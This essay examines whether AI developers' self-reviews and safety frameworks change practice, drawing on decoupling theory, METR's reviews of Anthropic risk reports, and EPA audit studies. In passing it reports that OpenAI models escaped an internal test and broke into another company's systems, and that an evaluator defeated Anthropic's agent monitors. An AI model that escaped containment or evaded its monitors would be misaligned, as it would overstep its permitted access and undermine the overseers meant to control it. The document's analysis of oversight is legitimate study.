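# Whether Self-Reviews by AI Developers Under External Pressure Produce Real Change

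## What a self-review is and what would count as real change

Companies that build advanced AI models regularly examine their own conduct and publish some of what they find. They do this on a schedule, after an accident, or because a newspaper, a court or a legislature has put pressure on them to respond. A *self-review* is an organization's examination of its own conduct, carried out by the organization itself or by someone it commissions on terms it sets. *External pressure* is a demand from outside the organization that it examine or report on itself. Whether a self-review under external pressure produces real change depends on whether the developer acts differently afterwards and whether the risk goes down.

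The evidence so far is mixed. Developers have found and published real lapses of their own, but much of the change that outsiders can observe is in documents. Outside evaluators who saw confidential material have sometimes agreed with a company's conclusion about risk but rejected its argument for it.

### Forms of self-review

The simplest form of self-review is an internal post-mortem, in which engineers reconstruct an incident, look for its causes and list repairs. They know the systems better than outsiders do, but they work for the people whose decisions they are reviewing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust such self-assessment. Members of close-knit teams tend to suppress their doubts, and a developer hurrying to release a product has a motive to find it safe enough.

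A board committee has more authority because directors can question executives and demand documents, but they depend on management for most of what they know. Some developers have other oversight bodies with a similar role. In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, empowered its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of certain safety reports and to approve the reviewer, according to the company's list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

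A board may also hire a law firm. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, rate law firms as skilled at gathering evidence through interviews but probably lacking the expertise to judge advanced AI systems. They count attorney-client privilege as an advantage. Privilege can protect the findings from disclosure, which helps the client but may mean that nobody else learns what the lawyers found.

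The remaining forms of self-review are particular to AI. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for in its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as the ability to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the developer will have in place once a model reaches it. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Revising a framework can also be a self-review,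 because it gives the company an occasion to ask how well it followed the old one.

A *risk report* is a developer's published argument about how much risk its current models pose. Anthropic began requiring these reports in the February 2026 version of its framework, every three to six months according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, the part on misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) rests on eight main claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A *system card* accompanies a single model or system and documents its behavior, test results and risks.

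Whether a review counts as a self-review depends as much on its terms as on who conducts it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), the outside reviewers who wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal version of its report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions. Still, an outside review on those terms is close to the border between self-review and external review, because a company with a veto decides whether the public can read an unfavorable review.

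### Who applies the pressure, and what they can impose

Publicity is the weakest kind of pressure because journalists and campaigners can only make a company look bad. The company still chooses whether to respond, who examines the matter and how much to publish.

Customers can buy elsewhere, and a large customer can require evidence of safety in its contract. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do this by writing audit requirements into their purchasing rules. They expect insurers to apply similar pressure, since insurers may refuse to cover risks they cannot estimate, and some already refuse to cover harms from AI.

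Litigants, unlike customers, can obtain internal documents through a court and win damages or a settlement with conditions attached. But Homewood and colleagues point out that a review showing that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly may help to establish negligence in a later case. A careful general counsel will therefore prefer a review that stays privileged or has a narrower scope.

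Governments can put pressure on developers before passing laws. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists among the company's recent commitments the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Regulators can go further and specify the work. For example, signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models.

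Statute is the strongest source of external pressure, because legislators can attach penalties and a company cannot decline to take part. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. In SB 315, Illinois legislators added a requirement to hire a third party every year to independently audit compliance with that act. But the developer still writes its own framework. Breaking a promise in it is now a legal matter in California, but a company can amend a promise it finds inconvenient.

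### Four levels of change

An invented case helps separate the things people mean by "change". Suppose a lab's framework promises to test every model for dangerous capabilities before public release. A newspaper then reports that the lab's own engineers spent a month working with an untested model. The lab reviews its conduct and promises to test future models before internal use as well. Such a promise is realistic, since Anthropic devotes part of its August report to its review process before internal deployment. Testing before internal use matters because developers now use their strongest models in their own research, and in 2026 OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and broke into another company's systems.

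The first level is wording. The lab adds a sentence to its framework, and anyone can verify this by comparing the old version with the new. The comparison takes an afternoon, which is one reason so much of the public evidence is of this kind. This evidence is informative but limited, because it covers only the text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scoring exercise, gave one company's framework zero percent for outside vetting of its safeguard protocols because the text didn't mention any. The company may have had the vetting done anyway, and a company with a perfect score may do none of what its framework describes.

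The next kind of change is in procedure, where the lab appoints someone to approve each model for internal use, writes a checklist and decides who can grant exceptions. To confirm this, a reviewer needs the company's internal process documents, approval emails and request tickets, as well as an interview with whoever runs the process.

A real change in daily practice would mean that engineers wait for testing to end before using a model. The best evidence is the date testing ended and the date an employee first used the model for work, for every model since the promise. If testing ended first in every case, including for models the lab never released, practice has changed. If the lab can produce the dates only for its well-known models, or if half of the models went through as "exceptions", practice has not changed much. The dates come from system logs, and staff interviews can reveal what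 the logs leave out, such as a habit of calling a model "experimental" so that the rule does not apply. However, employees who fear retaliation or hold a large stake in the company may keep quiet.

The last level is outcomes, meaning whether the new rule makes harm less likely. This is by far the hardest to show, because a short run without incidents could easily be luck. Suppose that before the promise, one model in ten caused a serious incident inside the lab. If the rule made no difference and incidents were independent, the lab would still have a 59 percent chance of getting through its next five models without one (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). It would need 29 models in a row without an incident before the probability of such a run by luck alone fell below 5 percent. Catastrophes are far rarer than one in ten, so counting them is not a practical way to show whether the rule works.

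A better method is to test the safeguard by attacking it. At the invented lab, an outsider could submit a model with a known dangerous capability and see whether the tests detect it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test at a real company. One outside evaluator spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Results like these do not measure how much harm was avoided, but they come closer to doing so than a policy document can.

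Real change means change in practice or in outcomes. Scholars of organizations use the word *decoupling* for a gap between formal policy and practice, or between practice and the result it is meant to achieve. Homewood and colleagues sort the information available to a reviewer into four tiers that correspond roughly to the four levels. Structural information, such as public statements and organization charts, covers how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information covers how it carries out those intentions, operational information covers what staff do day to day, and technical information comes from the models and systems themselves. The match is looser for technical information, since records such as logs provide evidence about practice as well as outcomes. Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer who sees only structural information, the lowest tier, may miss both breaches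 and gradual drift.

A developer can also make a change at one level instead of another. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own framework and, to its credit, published four ways in which it had fallen short. It had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy, and had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities out of some tests. In one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It changed its procedure to track missing techniques systematically. For the other three shortfalls it changed the policy, including by extending the three-month interval to six months.

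The company said it lengthened the interval because rushed tests are worse, and that may well be right. The three-day delay was also trivial. But a finding of "full compliance" the following year would not have meant much, because with the deadline twice as far away, the lab could have become compliant while testing less often than before. Only a record of how often and how well the lab tested would show whether practice improved.

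### Compliance and adequacy

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a *compliance review*, which checks whether a company did what its framework commits it to do, from an *adequacy review*, which checks whether the framework, as the company carries it out, is enough to keep risk low. They prefer "review" to "audit" for checks against a company's voluntary rules because an audit usually involves more formal methods and often a legal obligation.

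A company can pass either review and fail the other. If the invented lab tests every model before internal use, but with a questionnaire that any model would pass, it is compliant, but its safeguards are inadequate. If it runs excellent tests and forgets to file the approval form, it is in breach, but the missing form makes no one less safe.

Whether compliance is easier to check than adequacy depends on how firm the promise is. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative", and a reviewer can hardly judge whether a company has respected a threshold it is still defining. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic also says that the goals on its public safety roadmap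 are not hard commitments. It argues that if careful developers paused while others pressed on, the least careful would set the pace. Whatever the merits of that argument, the change leaves a compliance reviewer with fewer promises to check, which makes the review of adequacy more important.

Much of the outside evidence on adequacy comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk. In its review of one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish it. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.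 On the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again supported the company's view that catastrophic risk was low, but the reviewers thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The judgment about the threshold is closer to compliance than to adequacy, because it bears on whether the company applied its own rule correctly.

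METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks, the documents it reviews, in 2023. It is funded by donations and says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, although the companies give it substantial free use of their models. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

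Not everyone regards this as independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not one, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and close personal ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It does publish findings like the one on the February report, which counts against the suspicion that it merely endorses what it is shown. But the objection about authority remains, since METR can report that a company's argument is inadequate but cannot make the company act on it.

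## Theories of why organizations keep their practice and rewrite their procedures

Sociologists and legal scholars have studied how organizations respond to outside demands for decades. Some of their theories explain why an organization might answer criticism with new documents and carry on as before, often without anyone intending to deceive. Others describe the conditions under which criticism changes what people do. Most of the theorists were writing about schools, employers and factories, so their work offers predictions about AI developers but no findings.

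### Ceremony and decoupling

The skeptical tradition starts with *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan. Researchers kept finding that staff ignored many of their organizations' offices, programs and written policies. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations have much of this formal structure to win legitimacy, whereas the usual explanation was that it coordinates work efficiently. A company with a safety department and No Smoking signs looks responsible to courts and insurers whether or not anyone obeys the signs, and a company without them risks a charge of negligence. Similarly, a manager whose plan has failed can point to the economic analysis behind it as proof of prudence, even if nobody read or believed it.

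Rules adopted for the sake of legitimacy often fit the work badly. A bus company, for example, has to serve its required routes even without passengers. An organization that defies such rules or admits they do not fit would lose support, and promising reform would concede that its present arrangements are wrong. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations usually keep the formal structure and let staff work around it, which is the original meaning of *decoupling*. Managers delegate to professionals and do not look closely at their work. Goals become vague, and information about results gets lost. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients instead of curing them, and try to ignore data on cure rates.

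In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they had their managers under control, and many adopted programs to buy back their own stock. These programs are a clear example of formal policy diverging from practice. In *Explaining institutional decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac followed them over six years and found that some firms bought the stock, while others largely failed to carry out the programs they had adopted.

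Decoupling survives only if nobody inspects too closely. Inspection can uncover embarrassing facts, and inspecting at all implies that somebody may be incompetent or dishonest. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organizations to inspect as little as possible and to make any remaining inspections ceremonial. They expected outsiders to cooperate, since accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to check them. A self-review suits both sides, because the organization can show that it has inspected itself and the outsiders can stop asking.

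An organization can rewrite its procedures and keep its practice without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan called the confidence that such ceremonies produce "in no way fraudulent", because people who believe in an organization often work hard behind the scenes to make it function. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination from the center, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without anyone planning it. Such a gap is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, and a review team's sincerity does little to rule one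 out.

Meyer and Rowan also argued that decoupling is most likely where outsiders can't easily judge what an organization produces. A carmaker has to perform because customers and governments can inspect its cars and take it to court, but they can't easily discredit a high school graduate. Customers can judge an AI model's usefulness much as they judge a car, since they notice at once if it writes bad code. Precautions against catastrophe are harder to judge, as the graduate is, because a year without a catastrophe reveals little about how well they work.

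### Symbolic compliance and the courts that accept it

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at Berkeley, added that organizations help define the demands they claim to meet. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it. In a 1992 article, summarized in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, Edelman argued that this ambiguity left employers to interpret the law and measure their own compliance. They responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, many of which had no real authority. *Symbolic compliance* means adopting structures that signal attention to a law, whether or not they advance its purpose.

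Courts then became increasingly willing to infer from the mere presence of these symbolic structures that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found this in *When organizations rule*, which analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges were most likely to make this inference when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the case depended on something a court can't observe, such as a motive. Edelman and colleagues call this process *legal endogeneity* because the meaning of the law comes to originate in the organizations it is supposed to govern.

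In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used 989 opinions from the same data to estimate how much this deference helped employers. They counted a judge as deferring only if the judge treated a structure as evidence without even a minimal look at its quality. With other features of the case held constant, each structure a judge deferred to cut the plaintiff's odds of at least a partial victory by about two-thirds, and each structure a judge examined and found adequate cut them by about 70 percent. An unexamined structure therefore helped the employer nearly as much as one found adequate, and judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

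Written opinions do not reveal how a judge reached a decision, so some judges may have decided for the employer first and mentioned the grievance procedure afterwards. Krieger and colleagues report two results that make this explanation less likely but do not rule it out. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favor plaintiffs more. It was also just as strong in certain rulings without trial, where judges are not allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favor. Employers with many formal procedures may also have had better cases in ways the data do not capture.

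Some of the structures did work. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which plans with specific hiring goals, for which the employer was accountable, increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training and diversity evaluations did little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's later book, lists when a symbolic structure becomes effective among its questions for future research. Krieger and colleagues want judges to ask whether a structure is adequate, fairly applied and effective, which is close to an adequacy review. A court considering whether an AI developer took reasonable care would have the same reason to ask, since a safety framework is easier to see than the care it is supposed to show.

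Those who demand reform may also expect little from it. In *Do policymakers mean what they say?*, Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen (2024) dispute the usual assumption that policymakers take the practices they promote seriously, and argue that they often knowingly promote rituals. A company that responds to such a policymaker with a new document has provided what the policymaker wanted.

### Audits, and practice that misses its goal

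Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, doubted that examining an organization's unexamined structures would be enough to fix the problems they cause. As politicians demanded accountability, organizations formalized their work and made it auditable, but the public came to expect more assurance than audits could deliver. For example, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a university teaches well, but can easily check that it has a complaints procedure and that staff fill in the forms. The university then has a reason to move effort from teaching to forms. Power called audits of this kind "rituals of verification" and argued that they often harm the organizations that undergo them.

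*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) revisits three criticisms of Power's book. The first two are that it was too British and that it had no theory of the mechanism that keeps audits spreading, which Power has since tried to supply with a model of how audit trails form. The third, which matters most here, is that it "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning it drew on cases in which the phenomenon was already present. Even a large collection of hollow audits can't establish what share of all audits are hollow.

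Organizations may also follow their policies fully and still fail to achieve what the policies are for. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that growing demands for transparency push organizations to bring practice into line with policy, and that the gap between practice and its purpose is now more common and more serious. They call this gap *means–ends decoupling*, as opposed to *policy–practice decoupling*. The invented lab whose questionnaire any model would pass is an example.

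Bromley and Powell expect means–ends decoupling to make internal structures more complex, divert resources from the organization's core goals, and keep the organization in "perpetual reform", since nobody can tell whether the last reform worked. Frequent revision of a safety framework fits this description fairly well, but honest people learning about a new technology would also revise often, so one can't tell the two apart by counting revisions.

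### Responsive regulation and promises that bind

The more hopeful theorists take a more generous view of executives, who in John Braithwaite's account have both a profit-maximizing self and a law-abiding self. Calculating firms will exploit a regulator who only persuades, but punishing first will destroy the goodwill of firms that would have complied anyway. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) therefore proposed *responsive regulation*, in which regulators begin gently and match the severity of enforcement to the firm's conduct. In *Responsive Regulation*, they drew this policy as a pyramid, with persuasion at the broad base, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties and the loss of a license at the top. A *Brief book review* of the work by Regulatory Frontlines (2020) stresses that the soft measures depend on the regulator being able and willing to impose the harshest penalty.

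A self-review would belong near the base of the pyramid, where the firm examines itself candidly because the alternative is worse. Ayres and Braithwaite also revived *enforced self-regulation*, an idea Braithwaite had put forward in 1982. Under it, companies do much of the regulatory work, but the essay collection *Regulatory Theory* describes the state as keeping the central role in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement. California's law on frontier AI only partly resembles this, because the developer still sets the norms. A further proposal, *tripartism*, gives citizens' groups a place in the process so that the regulator and the firm cannot settle matters comfortably between themselves.

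Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, observes that gradual escalation has proved difficult in practice, although it is the part of the pyramid theory that academics and officials have liked best. Applying it to AI developers raises a more basic difficulty, because much of the pressure on them comes from journalists, campaigners and voluntary accords, none of which has harsher sanctions to escalate to.

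Christine Parker's *The Open Corporation* (2002) describes three stages in how a firm responds to an outside demand. Managers first commit to responding, then hire staff with the necessary skills, and finally build the purpose into ordinary decisions. Many companies stop at the second stage, with a capable compliance department that the rest of the firm ignores. Parker recommends keeping the company open to employees, affected outsiders and regulators, who should judge how well it regulates itself. The skeptics could accept most of this and add that decoupled organizations avoid this openness.

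A related claim is that public promises bind organizations over time, even promises they did not fully mean. A company that promises safety testing has to hire testers, and testers tend to think that testing matters. Employees and reporters can quote the promise back to the executives who made it. Meyer and Rowan allowed for this when they wrote that displays of commitment lead people to work to fulfill the commitment. Still, a promise binds only while breaking or rewriting it would hurt the organization more than keeping it. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 with little apparent harm to itself. Promises are more likely to bind when they are slow to amend and someone outside the organization keeps the old version.

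### Costly signals

An outsider who reads a self-review has to decide whether the company is careful or merely writes well. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) approach this problem with signaling theory, which Michael Spence developed for markets and Eric Posner extended to law and social life. A *costly signal* is an action that reveals a hidden quality because it is, in a phrase Toffel and Short borrow, "too costly to fake" for those who lack that quality.

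Suppose a reputation for care is worth 10 to any company. Publishing a code of conduct costs any company 2, so careful and careless companies both publish one, and readers cannot tell them apart. Letting an outsider read the monitoring logs costs a careful company 5 in staff time but costs a careless company 40, because the outsider will find its faults. Only the careful company opens its logs, so readers can now tell which company is careful. A law firm's report that costs either company 5 would not show them this, even though it is more expensive than a code of conduct, because both companies would still gain by buying it.

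Toffel and Short complain that government agencies have destroyed the value of such signals by making them too easy to send. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told companies in one voluntary program, WasteWise, that they could decide how much time and money to put in, which could mean only filling out a short registration form. Members of another program received press release templates regardless of their results. Firms must do more to get the reduced penalties offered under the agency's Audit Policy. They have to pay for systematic monitoring of their own conduct and report violations that the regulator might never have found. Toffel and Short tested whether such disclosures predict better conduct, and found that they did only for facilities with clean records.

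By this standard, most self-reviews are weak signals. A careless developer can announce with little risk that it found no serious problems, or admit that a test was three days late. It would find it much harder to let an outsider choose which records to examine and publish the result.

### A model of candid and cosmetic review

A small model shows how outsiders' trust in appearances can discourage candor. The numbers are invented. A company knows of a fault in its safety practice, and an outsider will find the fault with probability *q*. The company has three options:

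- It can do nothing. Discovery would cost it 100, so the expected cost is 100*q*.
- It can make a cosmetic fix, such as a new policy that changes nothing in practice. This costs 2 and earns credit for good faith, which reduces the loss on discovery to 70. The expected cost is 2 + 70*q*.
- It can conduct a candid review and repair the fault, which costs 25 whatever *q* is.

Doing nothing and the cosmetic fix cost the same when 100*q* = 2 + 70*q*, which gives *q* = 2/30, or about 0.07. The cosmetic fix and the candid review cost the same when 2 + 70*q* = 25, which gives *q* = 23/70, or about 0.33. A company that minimizes its costs therefore does nothing when *q* is below 0.07, chooses the cosmetic fix when it is between 0.07 and 0.33, and conducts a candid review when it is above 0.33.

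Without the credit for good faith, the cosmetic fix costs 2 + 100*q*, which is always 2 more than doing nothing. Candor is better than doing nothing when 100*q* exceeds 25, or when *q* is above 0.25.

| Chance of discovery | Do nothing | Cosmetic fix, with credit | Cosmetic fix, no credit | Candid review | Cheapest with credit | Cheapest without credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 | 25 | Nothing | Nothing |
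| 0.20 | 20 | 16 | 22 | 25 | Cosmetic | Nothing |
| 0.30 | 30 | 23 | 32 | 25 | Cosmetic | Candid |
| 0.50 | 50 | 37 | 52 | 25 | Candid | Candid |

If outsiders gave no credit for appearances, the company with a 30 percent chance of discovery would repair the fault. The company with a 20 percent chance would drop its cosmetic fix and do nothing, so its practice would not change. Removing the credit would therefore produce fewer announced reforms but more real ones, and a count of announcements would wrongly suggest that reform had declined. More generous credit would discourage candor further. If a cosmetic fix reduced the loss on discovery to 50, companies would not choose candor until *q* reached 0.46.

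If a frank report could later help a plaintiff prove negligence, and that risk added 20 to the report's cost, the threshold with the original credit would rise from 0.33 to about 0.61.

The model assumes that the company already knows about the fault, although finding faults is one reason to hold a review. It also assumes that the repair works, which Bromley and Powell would not take for granted, and that a single calculating decision-maker is in charge, which does not fit Meyer and Rowan's picture of an organization. The model has only one round, so no company can build or lose a reputation.

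Holding *q* fixed is another simplification. Toffel and Short describe a model by John Maxwell and Christopher Decker in which a regulator inspects a firm less often if the firm invests in monitoring itself. This makes sense if the regulator can see the investment, as Maxwell and Decker assume. But if a cosmetic fix also persuades outsiders to look less closely, lowering *q* from 0.50 to 0.25, the expected cost of that fix falls from 37 to 19.5 and the candid company in the last row of the table switches to it. The figure of 100 also covers only the company's own losses. If most of the harm from a fault would fall on other people, even a threshold of 0.25 may be far too high.

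### Predictions at the four levels of change

The theories agree about documents and differ about what follows.

| Theory | Wording | Procedure | Daily practice | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony (Meyer and Rowan) | Changes readily | New offices and rules appear | Continues much as before | No dependable change, and little data |
| Symbolic compliance (Edelman) | Follows the apparent demands of the law | New structures, often without authority | Changes little unless someone enforces specific goals | Little change, though courts may assume it |
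| Audit society (Power) | Moves toward what auditors can check | More controls and records | Effort shifts to auditable tasks | Uncertain, perhaps worse |
| Means–ends decoupling (Bromley and Powell) | Changes again and again | Grows more complex | Follows the policy | May not improve |
| Responsive regulation (Ayres and Braithwaite) | Changes | Changes | Changes if the regulator can and will escalate | Improve if the rules are sound |
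| Open corporation (Parker) | Changes | Skilled staff arrive | Changes if outsiders keep access | Improve if the company learns from them |
| Binding promises | Changes first | Follows the promise | Catches up slowly, if retreat is costly | Improve late, if the promise was sound |

The table has no row for signaling theory because the theory concerns what outsiders can learn. A review that a careless company would find hard to imitate may show that the company was careful all along. If so, the review is still worth reading even though it changed nothing.

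New policies and committees are consistent with every theory in the table, so distinguishing the theories requires evidence about daily practice, especially from organizations that faced similar pressure but different inspectors. If Meyer and Rowan are right, routine inspection should change practice little, because inspectors and organizations will both treat it as a ceremony. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect practice to improve where inspectors return and penalties follow. To distinguish either view from Bromley and Powell's, a researcher also has to measure the result the policy was meant to achieve, such as the amount of pollution or the number of injuries.

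## Statistical studies and field experiments on self-policing and auditing

Economists and management scholars have measured what happened after companies promised to police themselves. Most of their evidence comes from American factories, whose pollution and legal violations are on the public record. Comparing a company before and after a review can be misleading, so the researchers also compare it with other companies, and their conclusions depend heavily on which ones they choose.

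### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Organizations tend to review themselves after something has gone badly wrong. Suppose a thousand plants each average 10 incidents a year, with the number varying by chance. If the incidents are independent, about 49 plants will have 16 or more in a given year, with an average of about 17. If each of those plants then holds a review that changes nothing, they will average about 10 again the next year, and their managers can truthfully report that incidents fell by about 40 percent after the review. Statisticians call this effect *regression to the mean*.

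Real plants also differ in how safe they are, so a bad year is partly due to bad luck and partly due to the plant being less safe. If the plants' long-run averages vary about as much as luck does, the best forecast for a plant that has just had 16 incidents is 13, halfway back to the overall average of 10. If such plants typically fall to 11 after a review, the review accounts for only 2 of the 5 fewer incidents. To estimate what would have happened without a review, researchers look at plants that had an equally bad year but held no review. They subtract the change at those plants from the change at the reviewed ones, a method called *difference-in-differences*.

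King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found this kind of rebound in the American chemical industry. Firms with unusually high emissions for their size and line of business tended to improve fastest the following year. King and Lenox point out that chance alone could explain it, since a firm that has an accidental release one year will look better the next year if the accident doesn't recur. Outside pressure or a backlog of cheap improvements could also explain it.

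Even with a comparison group, the effect of reviews can be hard to measure, because companies that volunteer for one may already be more careful than those that don't, or may have more to hide. An honest review may also make a company's numbers worse, because the company starts looking harder and records more incidents, while a company that discourages reporting can appear to have become safer.

### Self-policing under the EPA's Audit Policy

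The best-studied program is the EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995. The agency's fines have two parts, one for the gravity of the violation and one that takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the law. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60 does not pay the gravity part. If it found the violation some other way, that part is reduced by 75 percent. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

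Toffel and Short tested whether plants that disclosed a violation, and so committed themselves to regular auditing, had fewer accidents afterwards. They counted "one-time releases", toxic emissions from events outside normal operations, such as a ruptured tank. They compared each disclosing plant with others in the same industry that had exactly the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two preceding years. The full matched sample had 19,986 plants, 688 of which had disclosed violations, but the analysis of releases included only plants that had to report toxic emissions. They followed the plants for up to five years after disclosure and measured each plant's change against its own past.

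| Disclosing plants, compared with matched plants | Change in toxic releases | Change in inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean recent record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Recent violations | 7% fewer (not significant) | No detectable change |

The average plant improved by about 0.35 releases a year, from a baseline of 1.7. Regression to the mean probably does not explain the improvement, because releases at the two groups of plants had followed indistinguishable trends in the two years before disclosure.

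The evidence for a difference between plants with clean and poor records is weaker than it looks in the table. If self-policing worked equally well at both kinds of plant, a gap as large as the one between 23 and 7 percent would still appear by chance about 6 percent of the time. In the 2011 published version of the study, Toffel and Short report that disclosing firms improved their compliance and environmental performance, and conclude that regulators were justified in giving them relief.

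There are two other reasons for caution. First, plants chose when to disclose, and a plant that had just hired a capable environmental manager might both disclose old violations and have fewer spills because of that manager. Second, the plants reported their own releases. Inspectors visited disclosing plants with clean records less often than before, so omitting a spill was somewhat less risky for those plants. A commitment to auditing should have made reporting more complete, but nobody knows which effect was stronger.

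The violations companies disclosed were often trivial. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared violations disclosed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with those the EPA had found through its own enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations and 17 percent of those in the agency's ordinary administrative cases. The average fine, before any reduction for coming forward, was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one in an administrative case. Of the 600 disclosed violations the EPA detailed in one newsletter, 511 were failures by a single telephone company, GTE, to tell local authorities about batteries at 229 sites.

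The policy's exclusion of serious harm accounts for some of this, but Pfaff and colleagues also show how the fines themselves could lead companies to disclose only paperwork violations. Let *F* be the total fine, *x* the share of it based on gravity, and *p* the chance that the agency finds the violation unaided. A company that stays silent pays *pF* on average. If it discloses, the gravity share is waived but it still has to hand over what it saved, so it pays (1 − *x*)*F*. Disclosure is cheaper when *x* is greater than 1 − *p*, whatever the size of *F*.

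Failing to file a form saves a company very little. In GTE's case, 98 percent of the fine was for the gravity of the violations, so the company gained by disclosing if the chance of detection was above about 2 percent. A company that has put off buying pollution equipment may have saved a great deal. If those savings make up half of its fine, it gains by disclosing only if the chance of detection is above 50 percent. The EPA's data rarely separate the two parts of the fine, so Pfaff and colleagues could not test this explanation systematically. They also raise the possibility that some companies disclosed small violations as "red herrings" to occupy officials who might otherwise have found large ones.

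These findings are compatible with those of Toffel and Short, who judged companies by their later spills rather than by what they disclosed. A plant that discloses a missing form may also maintain its tanks better. But the number of faults a company reports is a poor measure of its candor, and outsiders who reward a high number will probably get more reports of minor faults such as missing forms.

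### Being watched and being threatened

In a second study of the Audit Policy, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked why some companies kept their promise to police themselves and others didn't. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had adopted self-policing without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. This supports the weaker evidence on past records in the 2008 paper, although both studies draw on the same program.

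Inspections help where threats do not because the two demand different things of a company, even though inspections also depend on a bad result having consequences. When a regulator threatens to punish a company unless it starts auditing itself, the company can comply by signing a form and appointing a coordinator. An inspector who keeps coming back checks tanks and records, so having signed the form does little for a company whose tank is leaking.

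For the invented company choosing between a cosmetic fix and a candid review, the cosmetic fix costs 2 + 70*q, where *q* is the chance of discovery, and the candid review costs 25. Suppose a regulator now fines any company without a self-review program 30. Doing nothing becomes the most expensive way to hide the fault at any value of *q*, so every company will announce a program. But the fine does not affect the choice between a cosmetic program and a candid one, and the candid one is still cheaper only when *q* is above 0.33. If the regulator instead inspects more often and raises *q* from 0.20 to 0.40, the cost of the cosmetic fix rises from 16 to 30, and the company does better to repair the fault.

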